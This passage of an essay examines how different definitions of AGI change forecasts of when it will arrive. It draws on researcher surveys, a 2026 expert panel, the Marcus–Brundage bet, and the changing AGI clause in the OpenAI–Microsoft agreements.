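To play *Montezuma's Revenge*, the fixed model would need a simple program to send it pictures of the game and enter its moves. If it could learn the game within one conversation, it would be weakly general. If learning took several conversations, it would start each one with no record of the traps it had already met. The project agent can keep notes on every room, so its only serious obstacle is the SAT limit.

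Neither of these versions can operate a robot, so they can't build the car and would fail Barnett's test, even if they did all the world's paid desk work.

Even if the learning agent's robot hands can handle small plastic parts, it must still seem human for two hours to judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. A judge might ask it to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and a correct answer within a second would show that it isn't human. If its developer had trained it never to pretend to be a person, it would fail without lacking any ability.

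Continual learning does not affect any of these results. The project agent, with the same fixed weights but a robot attached, would be as likely as the learning agent to count as general AI. Goertzel would think the question omits the most important requirement.

### How the question changes the date

The largest survey of AI researchers at the time, conducted in autumn 2023, had 2,778 participants. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

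An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that people in the second group first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. The researchers couldn't say for certain what caused the gap.

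In a similar survey a year earlier, before most respondents had seen ChatGPT, the forecast for tasks had been 2060. A year of AI news brought it forward 13 years to 2047, but the forecast for occupations was 69 years later than that, in 2116. Both of the newer dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents hadn't yet seen the first reasoning models.

A panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, answered a more precise question in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition. AGI has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

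- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The standard is how well people worked in 2025, so it doesn't rise as human workers get better by using AI. The Charter's definition leaves that problem open. But "every" makes the first condition very strict. GPT-12 could beat top lawyers, accountants and engineers and still fail because of one occupation, perhaps labour negotiator. The fixed model would fail in most occupations. The project agent and the learning agent might pass, though the learning agent's robots wouldn't help it.

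The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because the experts also allowed a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, its overall probability reaches 50% later than 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating between the published figures puts that in the late 2050s.

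The panel answered between April 20 and May 11 (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*), so its members hadn't seen GPT-6 Astra or the autumn's mathematical results. They might well give earlier dates now.

Lee compares the panel's forecast with two others. The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on October 8, 2026, makes nine predictions for the following year, and the last reads in full "AGI 2027". Unusually, the report grades its own predictions. It rated two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and it judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to judge. It came true in 2023 by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, but it will very probably be wrong by the panel's.

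The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's programmers. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, expected this in 2028. That is 22 years before the panel's median date for AGI, but the two forecasts are compatible because an automated coder could be very bad at most other jobs.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

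On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage sort the tasks into three levels of difficulty, which appear to follow the order of their list:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
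| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Some of the required levels are above ordinary adult ability. For example, the bet between Marcus and Brundage requires obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could write.

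If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage would gain on average only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. But both men promised to donate their own stake whatever happens, so the result mainly determines who picks the charities.

Marcus and Brundage also addressed several problems that arise on Metaculus. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the result, which may take months. The ten tasks can't be divided among ten separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. A task counts if it was feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had done it. They later clarified the mathematics task, which now requires an AI to convert the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different fields.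 They left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

As of December 2026, the bet has about a year left. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Marcus had predicted no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Since then, Astra has learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people and formalised a long proof about fluid flow, which is good evidence on two of the tasks. There has been no comparable progress on Pulitzer-quality books, and the judges' taste will matter a great deal for tasks like that.

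The bet's scoring supports Forrester's complaint that some of the tasks sound like tests of superintelligence. An AI that did all six tasks in the first two levels, which cover what ordinary adults and experts can do, would still lose the bet for Brundage, because it must also do at least two of the four hardest tasks. Some humans can do each of those four, since people do win Pulitzers and Nobels, but hardly anyone could do two of them, let alone the other six as well.

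Marcus and Brundage have a partial defence, because they agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI was general, and didn't say that seven would show it wasn't. If Marcus wins, newspapers will probably report that AGI hasn't arrived, but the terms of the bet don't support that conclusion.

The robots are irrelevant to GPT-12, and the last two successes matter most. The fixed model might struggle to write a book too long for one conversation. The project agent could finish the book, but the judges would have to decide whether it was good.

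### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. In a description of its structure quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI said that its board would determine when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain if its board declared it.

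A later agreement apparently dealt with this by adding a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. According to the report, a 2023 agreement held that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming people at work, and notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

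The financial test protected Microsoft well, but it is a strange test of intelligence. A rival's price cut could delay AGI by years under this test without changing what OpenAI's models could do. The test is also partly subjective, because someone would have to estimate how much profit a system was *able* to generate.

Microsoft (2025) announced a new arrangement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Three things depended on AGI:

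- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer programmers access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would end.
- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would stop.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 in any case.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products ran until 2032 and now included models made after AGI, so it would have lost less from a declaration of AGI than before.

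Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the revenue share was roughly 20%, and that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. A panel led by Hendrycks could have rejected a system that a panel led by Agüera y Arcas would have accepted years ago. Even with an agreed definition, panel members might have disagreed about whether a system met it. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence described an argument over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met the Charter's definition. The policy writer Dean Ball thought it did, while Cotra and others disagreed. If Opus 4.5 had been an OpenAI model, a large sum of money could have depended on the answer.

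The chief executives of both companies had already dismissed the term. According to The Decoder, Satya Nadella of Microsoft in 2025 called a company's claim to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were still unchanged. Two months later, they replaced the process with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies.

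If OpenAI releases GPT-12 in 2031, Microsoft will have a licence to it whether or not it is AGI. If the release is in 2033, Microsoft will need a new agreement. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies tried a definition of AGI, a profit figure and a panel of experts before they settled on a fixed end date for the licence.

### Agreeing about everything except the date

A forecaster's date for AGI depends on an expectation about what AI will be able to do and a decision about what to call AGI. Suppose two forecasters both expect the following (the dates are invented):

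| Year | What both forecasters expect |
|---|---|
| 2028 | A model with top scores on every exam |
| 2030 | An agent that can run digital projects for weeks |
| 2036 | An agent that learns on the job and can operate robots |
| 2048 | Robots cheap enough to do most physical work |

Two forecasters who expect the same progress can give dates 20 years apart if one defines AGI by exams and the other by machines doing most of the work in the economy. Someone who reads only the dates will think that one is an optimist and the other a sceptic. Two people who both say 2030 may also seem to agree, even though one expects a better chatbot and the other expects mass unemployment.

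Some forecasts differ because people expect different things from AI, not just because they use different definitions of AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But Epoch also points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level machines will arrive. Time-horizon forecasts also leave the definition open, since someone still has to decide how many hours of independent work an AI must be able to do to count as AGI.

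The two forecasters can ban the word "AGI", as Chalmers suggests, and try to bet on something else, such as whether a robot will build the model car by 2033 or whether an AI will run the bookkeeping firm's accounts for a year without a correction. If they can't find any event on which their odds differ, they have the same view of the future.
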